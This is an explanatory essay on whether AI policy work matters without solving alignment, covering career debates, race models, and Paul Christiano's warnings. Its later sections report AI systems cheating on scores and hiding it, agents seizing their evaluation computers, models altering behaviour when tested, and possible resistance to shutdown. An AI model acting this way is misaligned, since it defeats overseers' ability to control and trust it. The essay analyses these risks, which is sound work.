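# Does AI policy work matter if it does not address alignment directly?

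## What the question is and who asks it

Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, agreements and norms that shape how people build and use AI. Many people who fear catastrophic harm from advanced AI see alignment as the central problem, and some of them conclude that policy work cannot matter much if it does not address alignment. Others think governments need many more people who understand AI, including people who will never work on alignment. The disagreement affects which jobs graduates take and which work foundations fund.

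Alignment is a problem because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour by hand. During training, the system produces an output, an algorithm compares it with an objective, and the training procedure adjusts a vast number of internal connections so that the next output scores better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, describes two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the objective is only a proxy for what the developer wanted. For example, a chatbot rewarded for pleasing customers may learn to flatter them. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits all its training data but is wrong in new situations. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

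It is less clear whose intentions count than the short definition suggests. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society. For example, a system that faithfully helps a criminal write malware is aligned with the criminal but with few other people.

Governance is the wider term. In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe describes it as the question of how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI, including how people make decisions about AI and which institutions would help them decide well. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, treats the difficulty of alignment as one of several unknowns that a policymaker has to estimate, along with who will build the most advanced systems and which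 interventions would work. People who put alignment first instead treat governance as support for the technical research.

### Careers and grants

Much of the argument takes the form of career advice. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people who want their work to do good, recommends both technical safety research and AI policy work in the US government to people who fit them. Its *AI safety technical research* says that path "may just be the highest-impact thing you can do with your career", and its *AI policy in the US government* says a government career "may be the best way for you to have a social impact". These recommendations don't rank the two paths for a reader who would be good at either.

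In 2022, users of a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, compared how many people worked on technical AI safety and on AI policy. In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, tlevin (2022) estimated that only 100 to 200 people worked full-time on technical safety and urged more to try it. Locke_USA, a commenter with some years in policy, guessed that the number doing good applied work on AI policy was in the low dozens, and doubted that someone able to do both should become the 200th technical researcher rather than the 25th policy specialist. Some commenters thought the technical count was too high and others too low, and Locke_USA expressed little confidence in the policy count. A shortage of people also matters only if the work is worth doing. tlevin softened the post in response to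 the comments and by May 2023 had dropped its conclusion.

Dafoe thinks the answer for a funder depends on what form advanced AI takes. If it arrives as a single AI agent far more capable than any human, after a short burst of self-improvement, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups likely to build that agent and on the safety research they would need. If AI instead spreads through the economy as electricity did, or many different AI systems develop side by side, the danger has many sources, existing institutions do more to determine the outcome, and a funder should spread the money over a wider range of problems. Dafoe gives weight to all of these possibilities and so favours a broad portfolio, though he concedes that breadth makes it harder to set priorities. A more basic dispute is whether technical and policy work are substitutes, where more of one lowers the value of adding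 to the other, or complements, where more of one raises it.

### Four issues that leave alignment unsolved

Most AI policy work that does not address alignment directly concerns competition between the United States and China, the effects of AI on society, misuse, or funding for safety research. None of these solves alignment, and the reason is different for each.

- An agreement between the US and China could ease the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would give neither country a method for making a system do what its makers intend.
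- Rules about AI's effects on society, such as its effects on jobs, deal with harms that a perfectly obedient system can cause, since an employer replaces workers with AI when the AI does what the employer wants.
- Misuse means deliberate harm done by people with the help of AI, and a system that follows its user's wishes more closely may be more useful to an attacker.
- Funding for safety research comes nearest, yet the money pays for attempts at a solution and the attempts may fail.

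Bengio and colleagues make the same separation when they sort the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which result from widespread deployment. They class loss of control as a malfunction, help with biological weapons as malicious use, and disruption of the labour market as a systemic risk. A complete technical fix for loss of control would therefore leave much of the other two problems unsolved.

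Dafoe calls much of what remains structural risk, meaning harm that arises from competition, institutions or economic change rather than from one actor's malice or mistake. His example is the combustion engine, which led to strategic bombers and climate change, neither of which could have been prevented by stopping one person. He argues that such background conditions can deserve as much attention as the immediate danger, just as policies to reduce smoking can do more against cancer than chemotherapy does. The analogy shows that addressing underlying causes can be the better use of effort, but not that any particular AI policy resembles a campaign against smoking. Epidemiologists measured the link between cigarettes and cancer, whereas the link between, say, mass unemployment and an AI catastrophe is a conjecture.

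### Policy capacity

AI policy work that does not address alignment and has not yet produced a law might still have added to policy capacity. Policy capacity is the people, knowledge, money, authority and contacts that let a government or its advisers make good decisions about AI and carry them out.

The idea comes most clearly from what Dafoe calls the asset-decision model of research. Research first produces assets. Later, someone such as a general, chief executive, diplomat or head of state draws on them to make an important decision well. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but Dafoe also counts a shared perception of the risks, competent advisers with good motives, and the credibility and connections that get those advisers a hearing.

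How much a funder should pay for research depends on which of its benefits count. On what Dafoe calls the product model, the value lies mainly in written answers to specific questions. Vaccine research during the COVID-19 pandemic fits this model, because everyone knew what the product was and what it would be for. On the field-building model, most of the value lies in how the research affects the researchers and their field. It draws in experts from other disciplines, trains and screens junior researchers, places them in jobs, and gives some of them the standing to be heard. If a foundation pays a young economist to write about AI and competition law and nobody reads the paper, the grant has failed on the product model, but it may still have succeeded on the field-building model if the economist joins a regulator three years later and knows which engineers to call.

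Dafoe estimates that most of the value of AI governance research, "perhaps ~80%", comes from assets other than the written product. For technical safety research, he thinks the written product accounts for a larger share, though still less than half. These figures are his judgement, and he offers no data or method for them. At the time, he directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, the kind of research group that a high estimate favours. The claim is also hard to refute, because defenders of a field that prepares for future decisions can always point to decisions that have not yet come.

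Dafoe qualifies this by writing that the product model becomes more important as a problem becomes clearer, grows urgent and requires a written solution, such as the constitution of a new institution. By that reasoning, the 80% should have shrunk since 2020, because legislators in California and New York have since written rules for the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and people who draft statutes need specific answers. Dafoe adds that tacit knowledge matters even when a problem requires a written solution. He also does not advise researchers to neglect the product, since he thinks that producing good research may be the best way to build a field.

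Dafoe's main historical case is the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But the attempt at control, in 1945 and 1946, depended on details that nobody could have planned for in 1913, including espionage, the technicalities of making a bomb and the personalities around President Truman. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, relied on the technical brilliance of people such as Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost derailed it, and Bernard Baruch, in Dafoe's account, distorted it and advocated it poorly. Dafoe concludes that a government needs experts on hand in many subjects who are ready to adapt what they know and have trusted access to people in power.

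The case suggests that knowledgeable people near the decision help only if they are right and somebody can check them. This is a weaker claim than that capacity works. The experts existed and some of them had access, but international control still failed. Groves was a well-placed insider who, Dafoe notes, used his monopoly on information to spread the false belief that America would long remain the only nuclear power.

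### Policy windows

The case for building capacity early rests on the idea of a policy window, a short period, often after a crisis, in which a stalled measure can pass. If governments made decisions at a steady pace, people could acquire expertise as they needed it, and capacity would be worth less. The political scientist John Kingdon set out the theory in 1984. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes three streams of activity that run separately: problems that compete for attention, ideas and solutions that specialists develop, and political conditions. Occasionally a window opens in which someone can join the three. Kingdon called the people who spend their time and money on joining them policy entrepreneurs.

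In 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago meat industry, and four months later Congress passed new meat safety laws. In Kingdon's terms, the book drew attention to a problem. For a law to follow so quickly, somebody also had to have a workable proposal, and enough politicians had to want it.

80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide first published in November 2025, bases its advice about timing on this theory. Its examples include *The Jungle* and COVID-19. When the pandemic began, specialists who had worked on biosecurity for years quickly became trusted advisers, while people who switched to the subject after the outbreak risked arriving too late. The guide therefore advises people to build expertise and connections before an issue becomes urgent, and to accept early jobs unrelated to AI if those jobs teach them how Washington works. An intern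 in Congress may mostly answer telephones but still make contacts that matter later. For people who expect the decisive choices within three to five years, the guide suggests faster routes, such as short master's degrees, fellowships and jobs on congressional staff. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter*, published in February 2026, repeats the core of this advice and includes readiness for windows among its main recommendations.

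Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* argues that political interest in AI safety will rise and fall, and that the time to prepare is when it is low. One of its suggestions is to help governments prepare for an acute incident, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Officials have reason to prepare for one whatever they think of more extreme risks.

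The theory of policy windows is easier to apply afterwards than beforehand, so someone who spends five years preparing for a window is betting that one will open without knowing when. DeLeo and colleagues report the criticism that scholars who use Kingdon's terms do not define them the same way. The examples in the 80,000 Hours guide range from the four months after *The Jungle* to a restriction on cigarette advertising that, by the guide's count, took nine years. The reference article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes how sudden, harmful events can open a window, but cautions that they operate differently at different times and in different fields of policy.

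Laws passed during a policy window may also be poor. 80,000 Hours recalls that Congress answered the opioid epidemic with major laws in 2016 and 2018. Deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while the danger had shifted to illegally made fentanyl. Lawmakers could make the same mistake with AI. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. A crisis tends to force governments to act early. This is a reason to have competent people in place, and not to count every new law as a success for those who helped write it.

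### Five questions

The value of policy capacity is hard to define precisely, though it is easy to assert. Five questions make the assertion testable, whether it concerns a fellowship, a research grant or a law.

1. Who had the expertise? The answer should name particular people or organisations and say what they knew that the decision-makers did not.
2. Which decision did it reach? Advice that no official, legislator or company used may still have trained the adviser, but that is a smaller claim.
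3. What changed? A law on the books and a change in what companies or agencies do are different results, as the opioid laws showed.
4. Would it have happened anyway? The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person or programme. Nobody can observe it directly, so the evidence is usually indirect: a rival proposal, a close vote, a similar country that acted differently.
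5. Does it bear on misaligned AI? Policy work can be worth doing when the answer is no, but people who put alignment first will want to know whether it makes a misaligned system less likely, or less dangerous if someone builds one.

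## The argument that policy is only a substitute, and the replies

Whether policy work is relevant to misaligned AI matters most to people who accept the technical-first argument. That argument is that success depends on solving alignment, so able people should do technical research before policy. On this view, policy work loses most of its value if researchers fail to solve alignment.

In a June 2022 forum post, Trevor Levin (posting as tlevin) wrote that policy work and other careers around AI can do a lot of good, but "that impact is predicated on the technical researchers, at some point, solving the problems". He concluded that a community that puts a large part of its effort outside technical research is probably misallocating it. He also argued that people can't know how good they would be at something until they try it, so they should start with whatever would do the most good if they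 turned out to be excellent at it. They should move to the next option only on good evidence that they are unsuited to the first. Levin ranked technical research first. If it is more than ten times as valuable as policy work, he reasoned, then adding 0.01% to the technical effort does more good than adding 0.1% to the policy effort.

Levin was about 90% confident that more people in effective altruism should plan to do technical research than were planning to at the time, and about 70% confident that more than half of those early in their careers should try it. He planned to work in governance himself, so he was not defending his own choice of career.

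Even if success requires a technical solution, the next person may not need to work on one. A health ministry that waits for a vaccine before it hires nurses and buys refrigerators will distribute the vaccine late. The best task for the next person depends on how many people already work on each task, how hard each task is, and whether the technical solution would be useful without the other work.

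### What Locke_USA replied

The commenter Locke_USA pointed to the shortage of people in applied policy work and also challenged Levin's picture of the dangers. Locke_USA read Levin's argument as assuming that policy succeeds by getting more money for technical research. But policy could also change which countries have advanced AI, speed up or slow down its development, stop people who want to use it as a weapon, or limit its effects on nuclear deterrence. Someone who has learned how government works can also switch from AI to another danger, such as biological weapons, as the threats change.

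Levin answered that he had not been thinking of research funding. He thought policy was very unlikely to permanently stop anyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all intellectual work at least as well as people. If AGI is coming anyway, success ultimately depends on somebody solving alignment first. He still wanted to work in governance because governments could improve the odds of that.

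Locke_USA then raised the adoption problem, which is getting every relevant developer to use a safety method once it exists. Nuclear weapons safety measures sometimes went unused for decades after they were invented. If the same happened with AI, government action might be necessary even after researchers had solved alignment. Locke_USA pointed out that one could then reverse Levin's argument and say that success ultimately depends on thoughtful people in government, because technical work alone is very unlikely to remove the danger. Locke_USA concluded only that preventing AI accidents requires both technical and policy work.

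For misuse, Locke_USA went further and wrote that alignment research is neither necessary nor sufficient, while policy is at least necessary. The claim about alignment research is hard to dispute, since misuse does not require a misaligned system. The claim about policy is too strong if it means that only governments can help, since companies can refuse dangerous requests and guard their systems without a law. How much this should persuade a supporter of the technical-first argument depends on how bad misuse could get. Locke_USA thought it might threaten human survival in some scenarios, but did not estimate how likely those were.

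They also disagreed about how much technical knowledge policy people need. Levin had recommended a few months of study. Locke_USA guessed that perhaps a quarter of AI policy specialists should spend significant time on it. In more than three years of policy work, Locke_USA had never needed to tell useful safety research from useless research, and would ask three to five trusted people if the need arose. Levin replied that one still has to judge whether those people are trustworthy. The time spent studying matters because Levin had estimated that each year's delay reduces a policy career's lifetime impact by 10–20%. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought this too high. Assuming a 5% chance each year that AGI arrives and makes later work pointless, he calculated a loss of 6.6%. Levin struck out his advice for people seeking influence in government.

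### Would developers simply take the solution?

Levin had heard an answer to the adoption problem at an event for young people interested in policy. The speaker was sceptical of policy, and Levin called him a "MIRI-type figure" after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that had worked on the theory of alignment for two decades. A student asked whether somebody would have to enforce a solution once it existed. The speaker said no, because the leading companies already want to build aligned AGI and merely overestimate their chances of doing so. He argued that anyone with a real solution could prove to the companies that it prevents everyone from dying, and they would use it because they want to make money and stay alive. If someone could not prove this, he said, they did not have a solution.

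The last step removes the adoption problem by definition. Suppose a method works, but only its few inventors can see that it does. By the speaker's standard, they have not solved alignment and must keep working until they can convince a chief executive. This standard makes adoption of a solution nearly certain but makes a solution harder to find, so the overall chance of success may be no higher.

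Levin found the answer plausible at first. He expected companies like the OpenAI and DeepMind of 2022 to be easier to persuade than the military bureaucracy that had run the nuclear missiles. But he noticed that even on the sceptic's view, policy has important work to do in buying time before AGI arrives and making sure the leading companies are receptive when the solution comes. If the solution is likely to come from researchers in Berkeley, it might also matter a great deal that the leading developers are American companies that know and trust them.

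Locke_USA replied that the speaker had assumed favourable circumstances. Everyone would have to see clearly that the system would kill them without the safety method, trust the method rather than suspect an outsider of using it to sabotage them, and have time for a long, reasoned conversation. None of these conditions is likely if AGI arrives during a war or an international crisis, when a government might take over the technology and race to deploy it. The people in charge may then be unwilling to use a method that makes the system slower or less capable, or that takes months to apply. Companies competing for profit could face a milder version of the same choice. Locke_USA gave the speaker's scenario some probability but thought it "naive and irresponsible" to stake everything on it, and Levin agreed that he had probably relied on it too much.

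Another commenter, Jay Bailey, divided the problem into getting the first AGI to use an alignment solution and getting every later AGI to use it. Bailey thought the existing companies would handle the first if they had a solution. That leaves the later ones, though there would then be one aligned AGI to help. Levin guessed that the sceptical speaker would think that sufficient. But using an aligned AGI to stop every other developer from building an unsafe one would mean enforcing a rule on the whole world. Somebody would have to decide what the rule was and who controlled the enforcer, which are questions of governance.

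By 2026, people inside the AI companies were asking for government help. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped for voluntary slowdowns and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. The sceptical speaker was therefore right that some leading developers take the danger seriously, but Pachocki did not think their good intentions would be enough. When OpenAI found that year that its new model, Astra, was alarmingly good at hacking, it paused its largest training project. It later released Astra even though, as 80,000 Hours complains, tests could not establish that the model was safe. This shows how a company that takes precautions may behave when the evidence is incomplete, as it is likely to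 be. It does not refute the speaker, since nobody had a proven solution to offer OpenAI.

### How a race makes developers cut safety

Dafoe writes that developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to "cut corners". Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013. In their model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's speed is its skill minus its safety. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, and the chance that this AI causes no disaster equals that team's chosen level of safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team therefore values a rival's safe victory as much as its own when e is 0, and no more than a disaster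 when e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by L, and suppose the leader chooses safety x. If the other team lets the leader win, it can expect x(1 − e). To win itself, it must cut its own safety to just under x − L, and it can then expect about x − L. It will prefer to do this whenever

x − L > x(1 − e), which is the same as x > L/e.

So the leader can't choose a safety level above L/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead, the leader can choose a level of 0.5 if enmity falls to 0.4, and complete safety if it falls to 0.2 or less. Neither team is reckless, and both know how to build a safe system, but they still skip most safety precautions when enmity is high and the lead is small.

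Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that disaster can become more likely with more teams and, less obviously, with more information. When both teams can see that the lead is tiny, the leader can do almost nothing for safety without being overtaken. A policy that makes every company's progress public could therefore do harm, at least if it shows rivals how close they are and changes nothing else. The model is crude, because it assumes that a single winner takes everything and that the trade-off between safety and speed is fixed. Real companies sell to customers who may leave after an accident, and they can agree on rules.

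Technical research can reduce the speed lost to safety. Suppose, going beyond the paper, that each unit of safety reduces speed by k units instead of one. The same reasoning then gives a limit of L/(ke). With a lead of 0.2 and both k and e at 1, safety is 0.2. Researchers who halve k raise it to 0.4, as do diplomats who halve the enmity. If both succeed, safety reaches 0.8, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined, so the two kinds of work are complements. But if the lead is 0.5, either group can raise safety to its maximum of 1 on its own, and the other then adds nothing, so the two kinds of work are substitutes.

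Dafoe reached the same conclusion without the algebra. Progress in either managing competition or safety research can reduce the burden on the other, so the two are sometimes substitutes. They can also be complements, because a better understanding of the competition can show safety researchers where to concentrate, and technical ways to verify what an AI developer is doing can make international agreements easier.

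### A formula for the whole dispute

The race model covers only part of the disagreement between Levin and Locke_USA. A simple formula can cover the rest. It is the author's own illustration, its inputs are guesses, and none of the people mentioned here proposed it. Let P be the chance that advanced AI turns out well, and let it depend on four other chances:

- s, the chance that researchers solve alignment in time;
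- a, the chance that all developers adopt the solution;
- m, the chance that the world avoids catastrophic misuse and conflict;
- d, the chance that somebody prevents dangerous development altogether.

Then

P = m[d + (1 − d)sa].

The world can avoid a takeover by misaligned AI in two ways. Either somebody prevents dangerous development, or development goes ahead and developers both have a solution to alignment and use it. In both cases, the world must also avoid misuse and conflict.

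An increase in s raises P at the rate m(1 − d)a. This rate rises with a, so solving alignment and securing its adoption are complements. It falls as d rises, so solving alignment and preventing dangerous development are substitutes, because each makes the other less necessary. Work against misuse complements all the other work, because there is more to protect when the other dangers are smaller.

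Suppose a is 0.6, m is 0.8 and d is 0. The table gives P for someone who gives alignment a 50% chance and for someone who gives it a 5% chance, before and after one of the inputs increases by 0.1.

| Change | P if s starts at 0.5 | P if s starts at 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Add 0.1 to s (solving alignment) | 0.288 | 0.072 |
| Add 0.1 to a (adoption) | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| Add 0.1 to m (misuse and conflict) | 0.27 | 0.027 |
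| Add 0.1 to d (prevention) | 0.296 | 0.102 |

For the optimist, the four kinds of work are worth similar amounts. The smallest gain is 0.03 and the largest is 0.056, so a modest difference in cost could reverse their ranking. For the pessimist, the gains differ widely. Increasing the chance of solving alignment adds 0.048, twelve times as much as the same increase in the chance of adoption. Levin's word "predicated" fits this case, because there is little point in getting developers to adopt a solution that will probably never exist.

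The same pessimism makes prevention the best of the four, with a gain of almost 0.078. Someone who ranks technical research first because alignment is so far from solved must also believe that prevention is close to impossible or very expensive. Levin believed something like this in 2022, when he called it very unlikely that policy would permanently stop AGI. The technical-first argument therefore depends heavily on a political forecast, and machine learning experts have no special authority on that.

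The argument also depends on adoption. If the sceptical speaker was right and developers are certain to use a solution, a is 1. An increase of 0.1 in s then adds 0.08, while the same increase in d adds 0.04 for the optimist and 0.076 for the pessimist, so technical work comes out ahead in both cases. With a at 0.6, prevention is ahead whenever the chance of solving alignment is below two thirds. The answer to the question the student asked at that event can therefore reverse the ranking.

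### What the formula leaves out

An increase of 0.1 takes more work on some problems than on others. It might take a thousand researchers ten years to raise the chance of solving alignment by that much, while a small group of well-placed officials might do the same for misuse in two years, or the reverse might be true. The formula leaves out tractability, but Levin changed his mind because governance had come to look more tractable than he had thought, and alignment research less so. When he withdrew the post's conclusion in May 2023, he wrote that most effective altruists early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance, except those with outstanding talent for alignment research or a very strong fit for something else. He kept much of the original reasoning, including the advice to pick the most important thing and give it up only for good reasons.

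A commenter asked Levin whether such a reversal, within a year of the original advice, was a sign that people should spread their efforts over more problems. Levin disagreed, replying that if people had followed the 2022 advice, they would still have spent their time better than on almost anything other than AI governance. But estimates of tractability are mostly impressions and can change quickly, so Levin's new view may not last any longer than the old one.

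The four chances also affect one another. A safety method that costs little to run is easier to adopt, so good technical work can raise both s and a. A race lowers both, because developers have less time to find a solution and less reason to use one. Slowing development raises s if researchers use the extra time well. A temporary slowdown can therefore complement alignment research, although permanent prevention is a substitute for it.

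Policy can also do damage. A government that treats AI as a contest between nations, for instance, might increase the risk of war. 80,000 Hours recommends national security careers to some readers but warns that these jobs carry a real risk of doing harm, for example by lending legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI. Competent people can reduce this risk, but having more people work on policy does not always raise any of the four chances.

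Technical research can have drawbacks of this kind too. In an interview with Liron Shapira, Stephen Casper, who was about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, said he would prefer less research on alignment. Casper is relatively unworried about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, escaping control and killing everyone. He worries more about a handful of companies controlling extremely powerful AI and leaving the public enfeebled. If those companies are the danger, making their AI more obedient may strengthen the companies. In the formula, an increase in s would then come with a decrease in m. Few people who fear an AI takeover would accept this trade, but it follows from Casper's view of the risks. Someone unsure which danger is greater therefore can't assume that technical research is the safe choice. The formula also leaves out slow economic and political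 harms.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turns to policy

The institute whose name Levin borrowed for his sceptical speaker later changed its priorities. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication before research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The institute's head, Malo Bourgon, was still discussing such an agreement two years later in an interview with Greenberg (2026), *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*

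The institute moved from the alignment row of the table to the prevention row because it became more pessimistic about solving alignment, not because it decided alignment was less important than it had thought. On this reasoning, policy becomes more valuable as the prospects for alignment get worse because it is a substitute, so calling it "only a substitute" is a poor objection when alignment is not available.

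The change is not evidence that prevention can work, because the institute knew a great deal about the difficulty of alignment, after years of working on it, but much less about diplomacy. A halt would also have to last. Otherwise it would postpone the problem, and somebody would still have to solve alignment during the time gained.

### Christiano's case for slowing down

Paul Christiano has worked on both alignment and policy. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made chatbots usable. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that looks for a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail. From 2024 to 2026 he was also head of safety at CAISI, the US government unit that tests frontier AI. For a long time he expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers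 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation the same month.

Christiano set out his reasons in the Hinton Lectures, over three evenings in Toronto that November. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, where a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes for much better odds, but calls the risk exceptionally high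 even with realistic responses from governments.

In Christiano's explanation, developers reward models for high scores, and the models learn to pursue them, including by cheating. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to hide it better. His main example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the platform Hugging Face and took control of the computers running their evaluation. He thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to control anything further.

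Christiano doubts that companies could stop in time if they waited for clear signs of danger. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if development did not slow, there was perhaps one chance in three of superintelligence within a year. According to Patel's introduction to the interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano wants companies to pause further progress on algorithms now because their security is too weak to keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. If another country stole a superintelligence during a period of rapid progress, the company that built it could no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw its own models going wrong. In terms of the race model, the theft would reduce the lead to almost nothing.

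A late shutdown might also meet resistance. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that a capable system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. The public might not be able to tell whether a crisis was caused by AI itself or by a government or company abusing it. Christiano therefore wants to slow AI development now, until companies and governments have the security, institutions and risk assessment methods they would need to stop it later. He proposes measures including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

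This differs from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position. Christiano thinks the slowdown gives alignment research and its adoption a better chance, so he sees policy and alignment research mainly as complements. He still does technical work himself, though he has little confidence in any one approach. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he puts his own centre's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

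Christiano's numbers deserve caution, as he insists. He has no quantitative model and no comparable past events to count, and he calls any figure subjective opinion. His figures have also changed quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. By mid-November he told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He attributes the change to new evidence, including a burst of AI results in mathematics in October and a study of progress at Anthropic by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Outsiders can't check all of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted much of the report.

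One especially questionable step in the argument is Christiano's view that humanity might struggle to recover from an incident like the one in July if it involved a far more capable model. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agrees with him but expects that many people would not. A system that had seized control of its own scoring might stop seeking power once it had its reward, or decide that continuing was too risky. The humans in charge might notice before the damage was irreversible. thezvi also thinks people worry too much about rivals catching up with a leading company that pauses, though theft could change that.

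In the policy dispute, however, Christiano's case does not depend on his exact probabilities. Someone whose estimate was a tenth of his could still agree that the ability to stop is worth building before anyone needs it, and that this ability consists largely of security, inspection and authority, which alignment research does not provide.

### When AI does the alignment research

The technical-first argument assumed that human researchers would solve alignment, but by 2026 that was in doubt. Christiano told Patel the main hope was that fixes to present methods would be enough for the next few generations of models, and that AI systems would then work out how to control a superintelligence while rapidly improving AI itself.

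If this works, someone who spends five years after graduating training as an alignment researcher may find that AI systems already do most of the work that training was for. Ordinary human research would lose value, and the remaining value would be in work that produces results early or that AI can't be trusted to do. The obvious candidates are choosing problems and checking answers. The ability to tell a sound alignment result from a persuasive fake would become more valuable, because AI could produce many of both.

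Some research is easier to check than the rest. Tom Reed reports that the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks theoretical work may be unusually easy to automate, since models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. An organisation called Resolution plans to combine mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists with a large amount of this automation. A verified proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real AI system, so a human expert might still find a mistake there.

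Experiments on real models are harder to judge. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour accordingly. He also expects large parts of AI development to become so hard for people to follow that they will have to rely on AI to review AI. A developer who used a misaligned system to solve alignment could receive work that looks excellent but fails when it matters.

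Unless developers decide to devote computing power to safety, automated research could also speed up capabilities more than alignment, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. 80,000 Hours, summarising METR's study, says that AI at Anthropic was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work. Developers can measure that kind of progress with test scores, but a model that has learned to look aligned may get the same score as one that is aligned.

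In the formula, policy has value under either outcome. If automated research succeeds and raises the chance of a solution from 0.05 to 0.5, the value of the same improvement in adoption rises from 0.004 to 0.04. If it mainly makes AI more capable, the chance of a solution in time stays low and prevention remains more valuable. Someone who expects AI to take over the research has less reason to prioritize human technical work, though policy work may still be expensive or unlikely to succeed.

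Irving also sees value in negative results. A proof that an approach to alignment faces a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down, and might persuade people whom a general warning would not. A company that received such a proof would still have to decide whether to abandon an approach it had already paid for while its competitors carried on.

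## The Horizon Fellowship and other routes into government

A government that wanted to slow a race or enforce a safety method would need staff who understand AI, and the US Congress has few of them. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* that, as of October 2026, apparently no member of the House of Representatives directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. In other offices an assistant handles AI along with several other subjects, and most of the technical knowledge comes from committee staff.

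Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, on congressional staff who come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Technology companies are happy to advise them. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, and much of this kind of spending now goes towards influencing AI policy.

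Fellowships give Congress another source of advice. A non-profit pays someone with technical knowledge to work in a government office for a year or two, an arrangement US law has allowed since 1970.

### How the Horizon Fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a non-profit in Washington. Its co-founder and director, the political scientist Remco Zwetsloot, had previously helped recruit staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that many applicants knew the technology well but had no policy experience, so hiring them was risky. He said it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot set up the Horizon Fellowship to help technical people move into policy. Open Philanthropy (since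 renamed Coefficient Giving), a large funder with close ties to effective altruism, incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class.

Applicants don't need policy experience. They answer written questions, and those who advance have interviews and short paid work tests. Successful applicants then go through three stages, which Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out for the 2027 cohort.

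1. From January to March, fellows take about ten weeks of part-time remote training while they keep their jobs or finish their degrees. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and they end with a weekend in Washington.
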